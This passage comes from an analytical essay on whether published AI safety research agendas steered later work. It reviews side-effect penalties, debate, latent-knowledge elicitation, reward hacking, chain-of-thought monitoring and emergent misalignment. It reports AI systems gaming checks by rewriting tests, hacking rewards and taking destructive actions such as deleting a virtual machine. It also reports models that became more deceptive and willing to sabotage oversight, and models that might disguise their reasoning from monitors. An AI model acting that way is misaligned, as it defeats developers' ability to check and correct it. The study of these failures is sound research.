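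*AI Safety Gridworlds*, by Leike, Martic and colleagues, followed in November 2017 with a set of tests that take place on small grids. In the side-effects test, a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays stuck, while a slightly longer route leaves it where the agent can push it back. The agent earns reward only for reaching the goal quickly, but a hidden score also deducts points for leaving the box against a wall or in a corner. The two standard learning algorithms tested did well on the visible reward and poorly on the hidden score.

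This is close to the toy experiment in the 2016 agenda, and Leike and colleagues discuss several of the agenda's proposed solutions one by one, including the impact regulariser. When they announced the tests, Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017) said they were building on a recent shift towards empirical testing, and cited the 2016 agenda for that shift.

In June 2018, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, worked out what a good penalty would look like. At each step *t*, their agent receives

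$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the actual state of the world, *a* is the agent's action and *s′* is a baseline state. *d* measures how far apart the two states are, and *β* sets the weight of the penalty for that difference. The agent can still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty, but it has no reason to break a vase to save a few steps.

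The agent's behavior depends heavily on the baseline against which its side effects are measured. When the baseline was the starting state, most versions of the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a hungry person from eating it, much as the 2016 agenda had predicted. Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted removes that incentive but can create another. In a second test, the agent earned reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Some versions collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because it would have broken without them. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both faults by comparing the world at every step with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

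They also needed a measure that treats breaking a hundred vases as worse than breaking one. They used relative reachability:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

*S* is the set of possible states, and |*S*| is their number. *R*(*x*;*y*) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *y*. The penalty is therefore the average loss of options. It is larger for pushing the box into a corner than for pushing it along an open row, because the corner puts more states out of reach. The exact calculation is practical only in tiny worlds because it compares every pair of states.

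*Concrete Problems* may have influenced this work less than the shared examples suggest. Krakovna and colleagues cite it in their first sentence as a source for the problem, alongside a 2016 agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. They trace the starting-state baseline to research on safe exploration and one version of the inaction baseline to a 2017 paper by Armstrong and a co-author. If the same researchers would have learned of side effects through the institute's agenda or Armstrong's work, *Concrete Problems* had less influence on this item than the citations suggest.

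Other researchers soon extended the penalties. Alexander Turner and two co-authors replaced reachable states with a set of other goals the agent might have had. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives their penalty, called attainable utility preservation, as

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,a_0)\right|$$

*Q<sub>i</sub>* is how well the agent could then achieve the *i*th of *N* other goals, and *a*<sub>0</sub> is a baseline action such as doing nothing. The agent is penalized for any large change in what it could achieve, whether a gain or a loss. Krakovna and colleagues note that this measure builds on the first version of their paper. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner and his co-authors thank Krakovna, Armstrong and others for ideas. Turner's support came from the Long-Term Future Fund, a philanthropic grantmaker.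 *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) cites many of the same papers. This looks like a small group of researchers building on one another's work, which could mean either that an agenda had started a new line of research or that people were finally responding to Armstrong's 2012 request for help.

The penalties were hard to use in richer settings. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), agents built or removed patterns in a simulated world, parts of which changed at random. A simple impact penalty almost always reduced their performance on the task. It also made them do more damage to the changing patterns, because they destroyed new ones to bring the world closer to its starting state. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans judged the first results promising for some kinds of side effect but found that important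 challenges remained unsolved.

By 2025, researchers were finding harmful side effects in AI agents that use ordinary software. In tests for *TheMCPCompany* (2025), GPT-5 mistakenly deleted a virtual machine on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and could not undo the deletion. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 11 models each attempted 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. They caused unauthorised side effects in 15.2% of runs, and the rate varied almost fivefold between models that completed the tasks about equally well. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) covers coding agents that complete a task but also cause harm, for example by deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. Its introduction describes such harm from innocent requests as underexplored.

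That description suggests that the 2016 agenda did not create a thriving research area that carried on. Penalty methods are still in use, as *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* shows, but recent tests mostly measure how often agents cause harm, which doesn't require a penalty. To define unintended harm, the introduction to *VeriHarm-Bench* cites works from 2021, 2024 and 2026, but not *Concrete Problems*. The older agenda may have influenced those works, but people can also notice the problem without it, such as when an agent deletes a virtual machine. The case that the agenda directed new work is therefore stronger for the penalty methods of 2017 to 2021 than for the agent tests that followed.

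### Safe exploration before and after 2016

Safe exploration had a much longer history, including two reviews, from 2014 and 2015. Researchers had proposed penalising risky behaviour, learning from human demonstrations, practising in simulators and staying in regions from which an agent could recover. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mostly summarised these methods. Amodei says in Conn's transcript that this part was "more to summarize prior work", though he also hoped to extend that work to newer systems such as those in robotics.

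The reference list in a revised version of Krakovna and colleagues' paper, which includes work up to 2019, allows a rough comparison of safe exploration and side effects. They cite 12 works on safe exploration and the closely related analysis of safe regions. Eight came out before *Concrete Problems*, the earliest in 2002, and four came out afterwards. They also discuss four methods that target side effects directly, all from 2017 or later.

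This reference list is a poor substitute for a count of the whole literature. It comes from researchers who were writing about side effects, it omits Armstrong's 2012 post, and reference lists favour recent papers. The rate of safe-exploration works in it also rises, from eight in 14 years to four in under three, so safe exploration may have sped up too. The list does show that safe-exploration methods were appearing steadily well before the agenda, while all the side-effects methods it cites came later.

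The agenda could still have affected the form of later work on safe exploration. Amodei and colleagues asked for a varied suite of test environments to serve as a benchmark. *Opportunities for Practical Safety Research in OpenAI Universe* (Amodei, January 2017) presented the five problems again and gave examples of safe exploration, reward hacking and distributional shift in OpenAI's training platform. Leike and colleagues then included safe exploration among their gridworlds. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) provided environments and tools for measuring whether agents respect safety constraints while they learn. It matches the 2016 request fairly closely, and OpenAI staff had helped to write that request. The agenda's most plausible influence here was to encourage shared tests for modern systems, in an area that would have stayed active anyway.

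### Why the contrast is better evidence than total citations

The citation count for *Concrete Problems* combines very different kinds of use. A researcher who develops its impact penalty adds one citation, as does a critic or someone who mentions the paper in an introduction as an example of AI safety research. The count would also grow with the field, and with the fame of the paper's authors and their employers, even if nobody had changed projects because of the paper.

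Comparing the five items partly separates the agenda's influence from the effects of publicity and the growth of machine learning, because all five appeared in the same document on the same day, with the same authors and publicity. If those two factors explained all the later work, research on the five items should have grown in roughly similar proportions. If the agenda directed research, it should have made the most difference where few people were already working. On the limited evidence here, side effects fit the second pattern and safe exploration does not.

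Later researchers also credited the items to different sources. Leike and colleagues give a source for most of the problems in their gridworlds, citing *Concrete Problems* for side effects, the 2014 review for safe exploration, and a 2009 book for distributional shift. They knew the agenda well and praised its empirical approach, so they had no obvious reason to deny it credit. But citing a source for a problem's formulation doesn't prove that the formulation led anyone to work on it.

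The comparison has its own weaknesses. A handful of papers can make the literature on a neglected topic ten times larger, but would barely change the total for a busy one. The two items also overlap. Krakovna and colleagues write that machine learning researchers had mostly studied side effects as part of safe exploration, so some of the apparent growth may be relabelling. Side effects may also have been due for attention anyway. Amodei and colleagues suggested that the problem had received so little study because it arises mainly in complex environments, which agents were only starting to enter. If so, better agents could explain both the item and the research.

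Even so, the contrast suggests that the agenda mostly described existing work on safe exploration and distributional shift, but probably brought forward early research on side effects or drew more people to it. How much it did so depends mainly on what Krakovna, Armstrong and a few others would have done without it.

### Failures outside the literature

Another drawback of reviewing existing research is that the new list is likely to miss whatever earlier researchers overlooked. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares three of the five problems with failures of real systems. Its references stop in 2020, so its cases predate the spread of language-model agents.

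For safe exploration, they chose companies that improve self-driving software by collecting data on public roads. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. But the US National Transportation Safety Board named Uber's inadequate safety culture as the cause. Managers could check afterwards how the drivers had behaved, but rarely did. In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the driver could also have intervened by overriding the system, but relied on it too heavily and did not understand its limits.

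Raji and Dobbe also argue that harm to outsiders is often a known consequence of a company's choices. Their example is Netflix, which faced a lawsuit over subscribers' privacy after a contest to improve its recommendations. For oversight, they describe IBM's Watson, a cancer-treatment tool on which a Houston hospital had spent $62 million. Watson learned from guidelines and journal articles because privacy laws prevented the use of patient records, and its advice was often too general to help doctors. They conclude that researchers should derive safety problems from real cases and consider engineering practice and the people affected as well as the designer's intentions.

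Some of these examples fit the 2016 categories only loosely. Uber's car failed to recognise a pedestrian. It was not trying out an unfamiliar manoeuvre, so a better exploration algorithm might not have helped. Netflix chose to run its contest, whereas "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" covers only unintended harm and lists privacy and fairness as separate, related problems. The deletion of a virtual machine in 2025 also fits the paper's side-effects item rather well.

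The criticism is strongest on human supervision. Amodei and colleagues discussed whether an agent might act too often or too fast for people to check its exploratory actions, but not whether those people would still be paying attention. Raji and Dobbe cite a 1997 paper on how people misuse and over-rely on automation, so research on this existed, but in human factors rather than machine learning. The six authors left the problem out because of which literatures they reviewed. If they had started from accident investigations, they would probably have found it, though they would have had fewer machine learning papers to cite.

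## Agendas that asked for work few people were doing

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* probably had the most influence on research into side effects, which few people were studying when the paper came out. Some other agendas focused mostly on neglected problems. If agendas do direct later research, the effect should be easiest to see where few people were already working on the problem. But these agendas often promoted ideas their authors had already started working on, so they need to be checked, like any other agenda, for whether they described ongoing work.

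### Agent foundations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released its technical agenda in December 2014 with a short post, *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* by Soares and Fallenstein, concerns the mathematics of how an ideal agent should reason.

Soares and Fallenstein's agenda includes the problem of logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so a machine that knows the definition of π should already be certain of the 50th digit. A real machine has to work the digit out, and may have to bet on it first. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory of how confident the machine should be in an answer before it finishes the calculation. They also wanted to know how an agent can trust an improved version of itself, and how to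 build an agent that tolerates its designers' errors.

Few people worked on such questions. One heading in the agenda reads "Topics that are Tractable, Uncrowded, and Focused", so the lack of other researchers seems to have been part of the appeal. Still, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) cites papers from 2011 and 2012 on agents that modify themselves and agents that are part of the world they act in. Those papers and several from 2015 and 2016 extend AIXI, an older mathematical model of an ideal agent, so the later ones could belong to the AIXI tradition and owe little to MIRI.

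MIRI's staff had already begun this work. The institute later renamed the agenda and put it in a packet, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, with six supporting papers. Soares wrote or co-wrote all six. The latest entries in the packet's bibliography date from January 2015, a month after the announcement, so much of this research was probably under way beforehand. For MIRI's staff, the agenda mostly described existing work. It could still direct other people's work, and MIRI offered them the open problems as a guide.

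The best-known result came within two years, when Garrabrant and colleagues published a theory of logical uncertainty (2016) that Everitt and colleagues call impressive. Garrabrant had not written the agenda, but he worked at MIRI, and Soares co-authored the paper. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, reviewed five results that MIRI considered among its best from 2015 and 2016, all related to this agenda. It then gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about the research, and MIRI (2016) expected the money to help double its research team. Some of the new researchers may therefore have started working on these problems because MIRI hired them.

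Outside MIRI, the problems changed as people took them up. Everitt and colleagues describe several later agendas as attempts to turn "lofty" problems into concrete machine learning ones. They link MIRI's work on agents that accept correction to DeepMind's work on agents that people can safely interrupt. MIRI's next agenda also moved toward concrete machine learning problems, and Taylor (2016) wrote that many of its eight areas were already attracting interest from machine learning researchers. The original line of research continued on a small scale; the 2025 Shallow Review lists ten outputs under agent foundations.

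### AI safety via debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. Two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards each agent for winning.

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, are debating where a judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare everything about the two places, because each agent picks the strongest argument against the other's suggestion. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

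Irving and colleagues supported this claim with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they need. They replaced the human with a fast algorithm *H* that accepts or rejects a claim *q* after reading the statements *x*. If both agents play perfectly, the debate tests whether

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1$$

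Alice has an opening statement that leaves her with an answer to whatever Bob replies, and so on until the judge accepts. A judge working alone can settle only problems that are easy to solve (the class P). With one statement from one agent, the judge can settle problems whose solutions are easy to check (NP). Longer debates extend this to PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long that takes.

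For example, Alice states how many primes there are below some huge number, and how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points to that half. They keep halving the range until they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. The proof assumes perfect debaters and a judge who never errs, and Irving and colleagues presented it only as an analogy.

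They also ran a small experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw each image, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a neural network that could not see the rest of the image. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels and 48.2% when given four. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest side won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four, even though it had to beat all nine possible wrong digits. When the liar did not have to commit to one wrong digit in advance, the honest side's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

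Debate was the authors' own current idea, which they had come across while trying to understand amplification, an earlier proposal in which a person splits a hard question into parts for an AI system to answer. There was little or no research on debate as a training method for them to describe. They asked for better theory, experiments on value judgements with human judges, and natural-language debates "as soon as possible".

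Some responses came fairly quickly. Six months later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an agenda by Leike and others at DeepMind, listed open questions about debate, such as whether people can judge debaters who are better than them at persuasion and deception. The theoretical paper *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) followed a year later.

Experiments in natural language took longer, and researchers outside the original team did most of them. Typically, the debaters could read a passage that the judge had not read. Irving and colleagues had suggested such a design in 2018, so that a debater who knows more than the judge could stand in for one who thinks better.

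The first results were discouraging. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish et al., 2022) found that reading one argument for a right answer and one for a wrong answer did not improve people's accuracy. Longer exchanges worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), which used human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from only one expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), the debaters were language models. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without debate, and weaker language models acting as judges reached 76%, compared with 48%.

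These gains may depend on the hidden passage. Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information. So the evidence for debate is weaker when the debaters' advantage is better reasoning rather than more information, and that case matters most for the original proposal. Research on debate continues, including in DeepMind's safety team.

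### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* in December 2021. Its main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The system might have inferred that the diamond is gone, while a person watching the screen sees nothing wrong. ARC wanted a way to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions using the information the system has.

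The obvious training method is to reward the reporter for correct answers when people can check them. That could produce a reporter that honestly translates the system's knowledge, or one that predicts what a person watching the screen would believe. Both would give the same answers throughout training and disagree only when the camera footage was misleading. ARC's researchers proposed training methods and then looked for cases where each would fail.

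The report explained ARC's own current research, and the problem had precedents. For instance, Everitt and colleagues list informed oversight, which concerns understanding an AI system's decisions, among MIRI's earlier problems. But ARC also paid outsiders to contribute, offering prizes for new proposals in early 2022. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, totalling $274,000.

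Most of those proposals would surely not have existed without the report and the prize, since they answered a puzzle in ARC's terms and arrived within about two months. This is about as clear as evidence gets that an agenda directed new work. But the amount of work was limited, because a proposal might take days or weeks and its writer might then return to something else.

The later experiments are harder to credit to ARC. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (December 2022), Burns and colleagues looked for a model's knowledge in its internal activity. They trained a small classifier to assign probabilities to a statement and its negation so that the two added up to one, without telling it which was true. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the classifier was on average about four percentage points more accurate than asking the model.

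The paper's title matches ARC's problem, but Steinhardt, one of its co-authors, had also co-written *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which appeared three months before ARC's report and called for models that assert only what they believe. Either agenda could have prompted the paper, or its co-authors might have written it without either.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) is closer to ARC's problem. Researchers outside ARC trained language models to answer truthfully when a character called Alice appeared in the text, and to make systematic errors when the character was Bob. Simple classifiers could often still read Alice's knowledge from the model's internal activity when Bob was present. The test is much easier than ARC's, because the researchers knew the right answers and had created the errors themselves. The research continued, and the Shallow Review lists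 nine outputs on extracting latent knowledge for 2025.

### Unsolved Problems in ML Safety

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) presented a "revised and expanded collection of concrete problems" for machine learning researchers. Two of its four authors, Schulman and Steinhardt, had also worked on the 2016 list. The paper divided the problems into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Systemic safety means using machine learning to reduce dangers in a system's surroundings, such as cyberattacks or rash decisions by political leaders.

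The agenda covers both busy areas its authors knew well and areas where they had published little. At least 24 of its 210 references are to work by one or more of its authors. None of the 24 appears in the section on systemic safety, where the authors say that very little research applies deep learning to cybersecurity. On anomaly detection, they acknowledge active research, including Hendrycks's own.

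Hendrycks later co-wrote a post that covers many of the same areas and reports who was working on each. It also rates how neglected each area was from one to three, where three is the most neglected. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (June 2022) gives the same ratings nine months after the agenda.

| Problem | Neglectedness | Work under way, according to Hendrycks |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | 1 | Numerous researchers |
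| Calibrated, readable uncertainty | 1 | Many researchers |
| Anomaly detection | 2 | Many researchers, after years of community building |
| Trojans (hidden triggers for bad behaviour) | 2 | A field about five years old |
| Honest AI | 3 | A new area with a paper forthcoming |
| Avoiding power-seeking | 3 | A handful of people, including the post's authors |
| Forecasting for political leaders | 3 | The post's authors |
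| AI that does moral philosophy | 3 | Nobody |

The first four areas were well established, so the agenda mostly described existing work. Forecasting and power-seeking avoidance look like neglected problems that one of the agenda's authors then took up himself. The agenda may have helped him recruit, but he could have already been planning these projects when he wrote it. For moral philosophy, the 2021 authors had suggested starting with a system that does well in a philosophy olympiad. The post lists "Nothing" under what researchers were doing about this problem.

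The agenda's four categories spread further than some of its problems did, and writers can use them without starting a new project. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) divides approaches to AI safety into the same four categories, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) explains them.

### Signs that an agenda directed research

The best evidence that an agenda directed research is that outsiders took it up. Outsiders did most of the later experiments on debate, and some worked on latent knowledge. MIRI's staff, including people who joined after 2014, did much of the work on agent foundations. Hendrycks's group continued the work on power-seeking largely by itself, and nobody worked on moral philosophy in the first nine months or so. A few other features of the record can also serve as evidence, but all of them can mislead.

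An agenda that asks for work few people are doing can't simply be describing ongoing work, but people can disagree about how much work already exists. Hendrycks rated cooperative AI, which concerns AI systems that work well with people and one another, as highly neglected. A reader replied that Google Scholar had indexed nearly 10,000 papers on multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2020 alone. Whether the area was neglected depends on how many of those papers count as safety research. A neglected topic may also be about to grow for reasons unrelated to the agenda. Hendrycks expected honest AI to become less neglected soon because it was easy to promote to machine learning researchers, which would have been true even without a list.

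New authors on later papers suggest that an agenda reached people beyond those who wrote it, but this evidence is weaker when the new authors had ties to the original ones. *AI safety via debate* thanks Leike and Rohin Shah for comments on early versions, so both knew of the idea before publication. Leike then co-wrote the DeepMind agenda that discussed debate, and Shah now helps to run the DeepMind team that is testing it. Similarly, several of Khan's co-authors worked at Anthropic, which Amodei had co-founded. The idea may have spread as much through colleagues as through the published paper. The original authors may also have hired the new ones, as at MIRI, in which case the salary could have mattered more than the agenda.

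The influence of a distinctive method is easier to trace than that of a broad topic. If a later experiment uses two competing debaters, a judge with less information and a proposal from 2018 as its starting point, the proposal almost certainly influenced its design. This doesn't show that the proposal's list of future work mattered. Khan and colleagues might have run the same experiment if Irving and colleagues had only described the game. Researchers would also have had other work to do without debate. Irving and colleagues thought amplification had similar capabilities in theory, and that more such proposals probably existed, so some of the people who tested debate might have tested amplification or another proposal instead.

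The delay between an agenda and the matching work is useful evidence mainly when it is too short for the agenda to have prompted the work. A large experiment that appears a month after an agenda must have begun earlier. The time needed depends on the work, though, and people wrote ARC's prize proposals within weeks. A long delay is harder to interpret because it leaves time for other causes. *AI safety via debate* noted in 2018 that dialogue systems were still far from human performance. The first of the language experiments above came four years later, and the experiments may have had to wait for better models regardless of what anyone had asked for.

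The request for AI that does moral philosophy looks more like an attempt to direct research than almost anything else in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, because the paper identified a problem with almost no existing research and suggested some first steps. No one seems to have taken those steps by the time Hendrycks checked, so the request had no visible influence on research up to then.

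## Advances in AI capability as a cause of both the list and the work

If the experiments on debate had to wait for better models, the arrival of those models may explain the experiments just as well as the 2018 proposal does. The same doubt applies to other agendas, because most of them came out while AI was improving quickly.

In the common-cause account, a company releases a new kind of model, and users notice a failure that used to be rare or impossible. The failure is now easy to study because anyone with access to the model can try to reproduce it, so several groups start at about the same time. Someone writing an agenda has also seen the failure and adds it to the list, but nearly all the matching papers would have appeared without the agenda.

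Sometimes an agenda lists a predicted failure years before a new model makes it common, and few people work on it in the meantime. The model can't have caused the list in that case, but it could still explain most of the work. If advances in capability led to the work, it should start soon after the models change, regardless of when the agenda came out, and much of it should use methods that the agenda didn't contain.

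Figures for the whole field loosely fit this pattern. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The share of safety papers on attacks, defences, threats and limits on what models can do rose from 18% to 60%, which Silva links to the spread of chat models. The mix of topics in AI ethics stayed about the same.

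Some of this change comes from the definitions. Silva counted an attack on a chatbot as safety research but an attack on an image classifier as reliability research, so the safety total would rise if the same people switched to chatbots. The 2020 shares are also based on only about 35 papers. Agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers to 0.6%, but the number of papers went from about six in 2020 to about eight in 2025. The older theoretical work seems to have continued at the same level while a much larger body of work on language models developed.

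*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) found that safety publications had been growing since 2016, and assumed that the spread of deep learning was part of the reason. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also came out in 2016, so individual topics are more informative than yearly totals, which can't separate the effect of deep learning from the effect of *Concrete Problems*.

### Reward hacking

When Amodei and colleagues listed reward hacking in 2016, most of the existing work on it was theoretical. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe it as something researchers long treated as a curiosity of classical reinforcement learning. They define the underlying problem as a gap:

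$$\Delta(x,y)=r^{\star}(x,y)-\tilde r(x,y)$$

Here *x* is a request, *y* is the model's output, *r*<sup>⋆</sup> is how good the output is by the developers' standards, and *r̃* is the score that training uses instead. Reward hacking happens when training pushes a model towards outputs that raise *r̃* but lower *r*<sup>⋆</sup>.

This gap appeared in two methods of training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The language model may learn to be long-winded or to flatter the user. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the score comes from an automatic check, such as a set of tests for a computer program. Such a check seems harder to exploit, but it covers only the result, and a model that can edit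 files may be able to rewrite the tests.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) helps date the second change. It uses models from late 2024 for its reward hacking experiments because these were the last generation before training with verifiable rewards became standard.

Reports of reward hacking in widely used models followed quickly. According to *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported it in OpenAI's o3 and saw similar behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Palisade Research found something similar in reasoning models playing chess. Tests for reward hacking came next: *EvilGenie* in November 2025, *Countdown-Code* in March 2026, and both *Reward Hacking Benchmark* and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* in May 2026.

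Nobody seems to have published a yearly count of papers on reward hacking, so these dates are only a rough guide to how research on it grew. Some work came earlier, including two papers from 2022 that defined the problem formally and mapped its effects. But four sets of tests appeared within about six months, all more than nine years after the list, so they look much more like a response to the new models than to the list.

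The failure didn't have to keep getting worse for this to happen. *EvilGenie* found hacking in all three commercial coding agents it tested, but no significant trend over time across a wider set of models. Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less as they became more capable. The change was probably that people could now see the failure in products they used every day and measure it with ordinary programming problems. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* also found that most of the five models it tested hacked more often as the tasks got harder, which might be another reason the failure surfaced when it did.

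It is unclear how much of the hacking comes from reinforcement learning itself. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* raises the possibility that more capable models find more loopholes, and compares closely related models to separate the effect of capability from that of reinforcement learning. Both explanations point to a change in AI rather than to the 2016 list, so the distinction matters less for the history of the topic.

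### Chain-of-thought monitoring

People were writing about this topic before models were trained to reason at length in readable text. By 2022, several papers had shown that ordinary language models did better on hard problems if asked to write out their steps. On 3 August 2022, Tamera Lanham posted *Externalized reasoning oversight*, a proposal to use those written steps to supervise the model.

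She divided the work into three parts. Researchers would need tests of whether a model's written reasoning produces its answer, and models for which it does. They could then check the reasoning for deception or attempts to gain power. She also warned that training a model to reason in approved ways might teach it to hide its reasoning.

The recent success of written-out reasoning steps prompted her post, since the proposal depended on it. Reasoning models can't have prompted the post, because it came about two years before OpenAI released o1-preview. A commenter from Ought, a research organisation, replied that Ought was already making a similar bet on supervising how a system reaches its answers.

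Experiments also began before reasoning models. *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, which Lanham posted in July 2023, announced two papers from Anthropic. The papers found that models sometimes ignore their written reasoning and sometimes rely on it, depending on the task and the model's size.

Reasoning models then made the idea more useful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), the position paper that DeepMind's safety team helped write, explains why. When an ordinary model thinks aloud on request, that text is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as everything else the model writes. Developers train reasoning models largely on whether the final answer is right, so the reasoning is under less direct pressure to look good. Models that go on to misbehave often state their intention in their reasoning,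 with phrases such as "Let's hack".

About forty people signed the paper, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They asked how to measure whether a model's reasoning can be monitored, which kinds of training undermine monitoring, and whether models can deliberately disguise their reasoning. The 2025 Shallow Review lists 17 outputs on the topic for that year. The sequence fits a common cause well, because the same new models gave the signatories a reason to write their agenda and other researchers something to test.

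### Emergent misalignment

Research on emergent misalignment began with one experiment in February 2025. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected beforehand.

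The authors called the result surprising and almost immediately, in March, posted *open problems in emergent misalignment*, a list of ideas in six groups, from new training data to the search for a mechanism inside the network. They planned to try some of the ideas themselves and invited anyone else considering one to get in touch. The Shallow Review for 2025 already called the topic a new agenda.

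Comments under the post show readers already working in response to the experiment, and at least two of them had begun before the list existed. One commenter had published a detailed plan of experiments on Twitter a couple of days earlier and copied it into the comments. Another had first posted a set of questions under the original announcement. Others had tried to repeat the result, with mixed success. One person trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on a single chip and got an answer about imposing worldwide surveillance, then saw nothing as bad in 1,000 more tries.

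OpenAI's follow-up in June, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), found the same effect in GPT-4o after training it on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers. They found a "toxic persona" feature inside the network that could switch the behaviour on or off, and training on a couple of hundred harmless examples was enough to reverse it.

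The March list asked for new datasets, more realistic training, mixtures of good and bad examples, and explanations based on the network's internals. The OpenAI paper covers all four, but this overlap doesn't show that the list led to the work. The paper credits the discovery to the original experiment, and most researchers would ask the same questions about a surprising result.

The list also suggested that reinforcement learning in an environment with loopholes might produce emergent misalignment. OpenAI's team tested reward hacking on real coding tasks and found no broad misalignment, although the model became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. In September 2026, *Shallow Beliefs* returned to emergent misalignment from reward hacking. By then such loopholes were a well-known problem in ordinary training, so the paper's match with the list is weak evidence that the list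 prompted it.

Research on emergent misalignment has continued. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied how training and data affect it in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, and *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that it can stay hidden until a prompt resembles the training data. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), an open model trained on wrong advice gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time.

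Later researchers reused the original experiment's questions and inherited its weaknesses. OpenAI's team took 44 of the questions. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that under the usual scoring, a small model can look misaligned after training on harmless real-world data.

Both the list and the work here came more from a research result than from a leap in capability, though the models mattered. One commenter found that a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen gave misaligned answers only a third as often as a 32-billion-parameter one. A few years earlier, the same experiment might have shown nothing worth following up.

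### Predicting growth from earlier papers

If a topic was going to grow anyway, its earlier record might show it. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) looked for such a signal in 80,814 papers from five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025, and found that many topics stay marginal for years and then surge. Fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword about language models up to 2022, but 3,720 did in 2025. Reinforcement learning grew steadily, from about 138 papers in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025.

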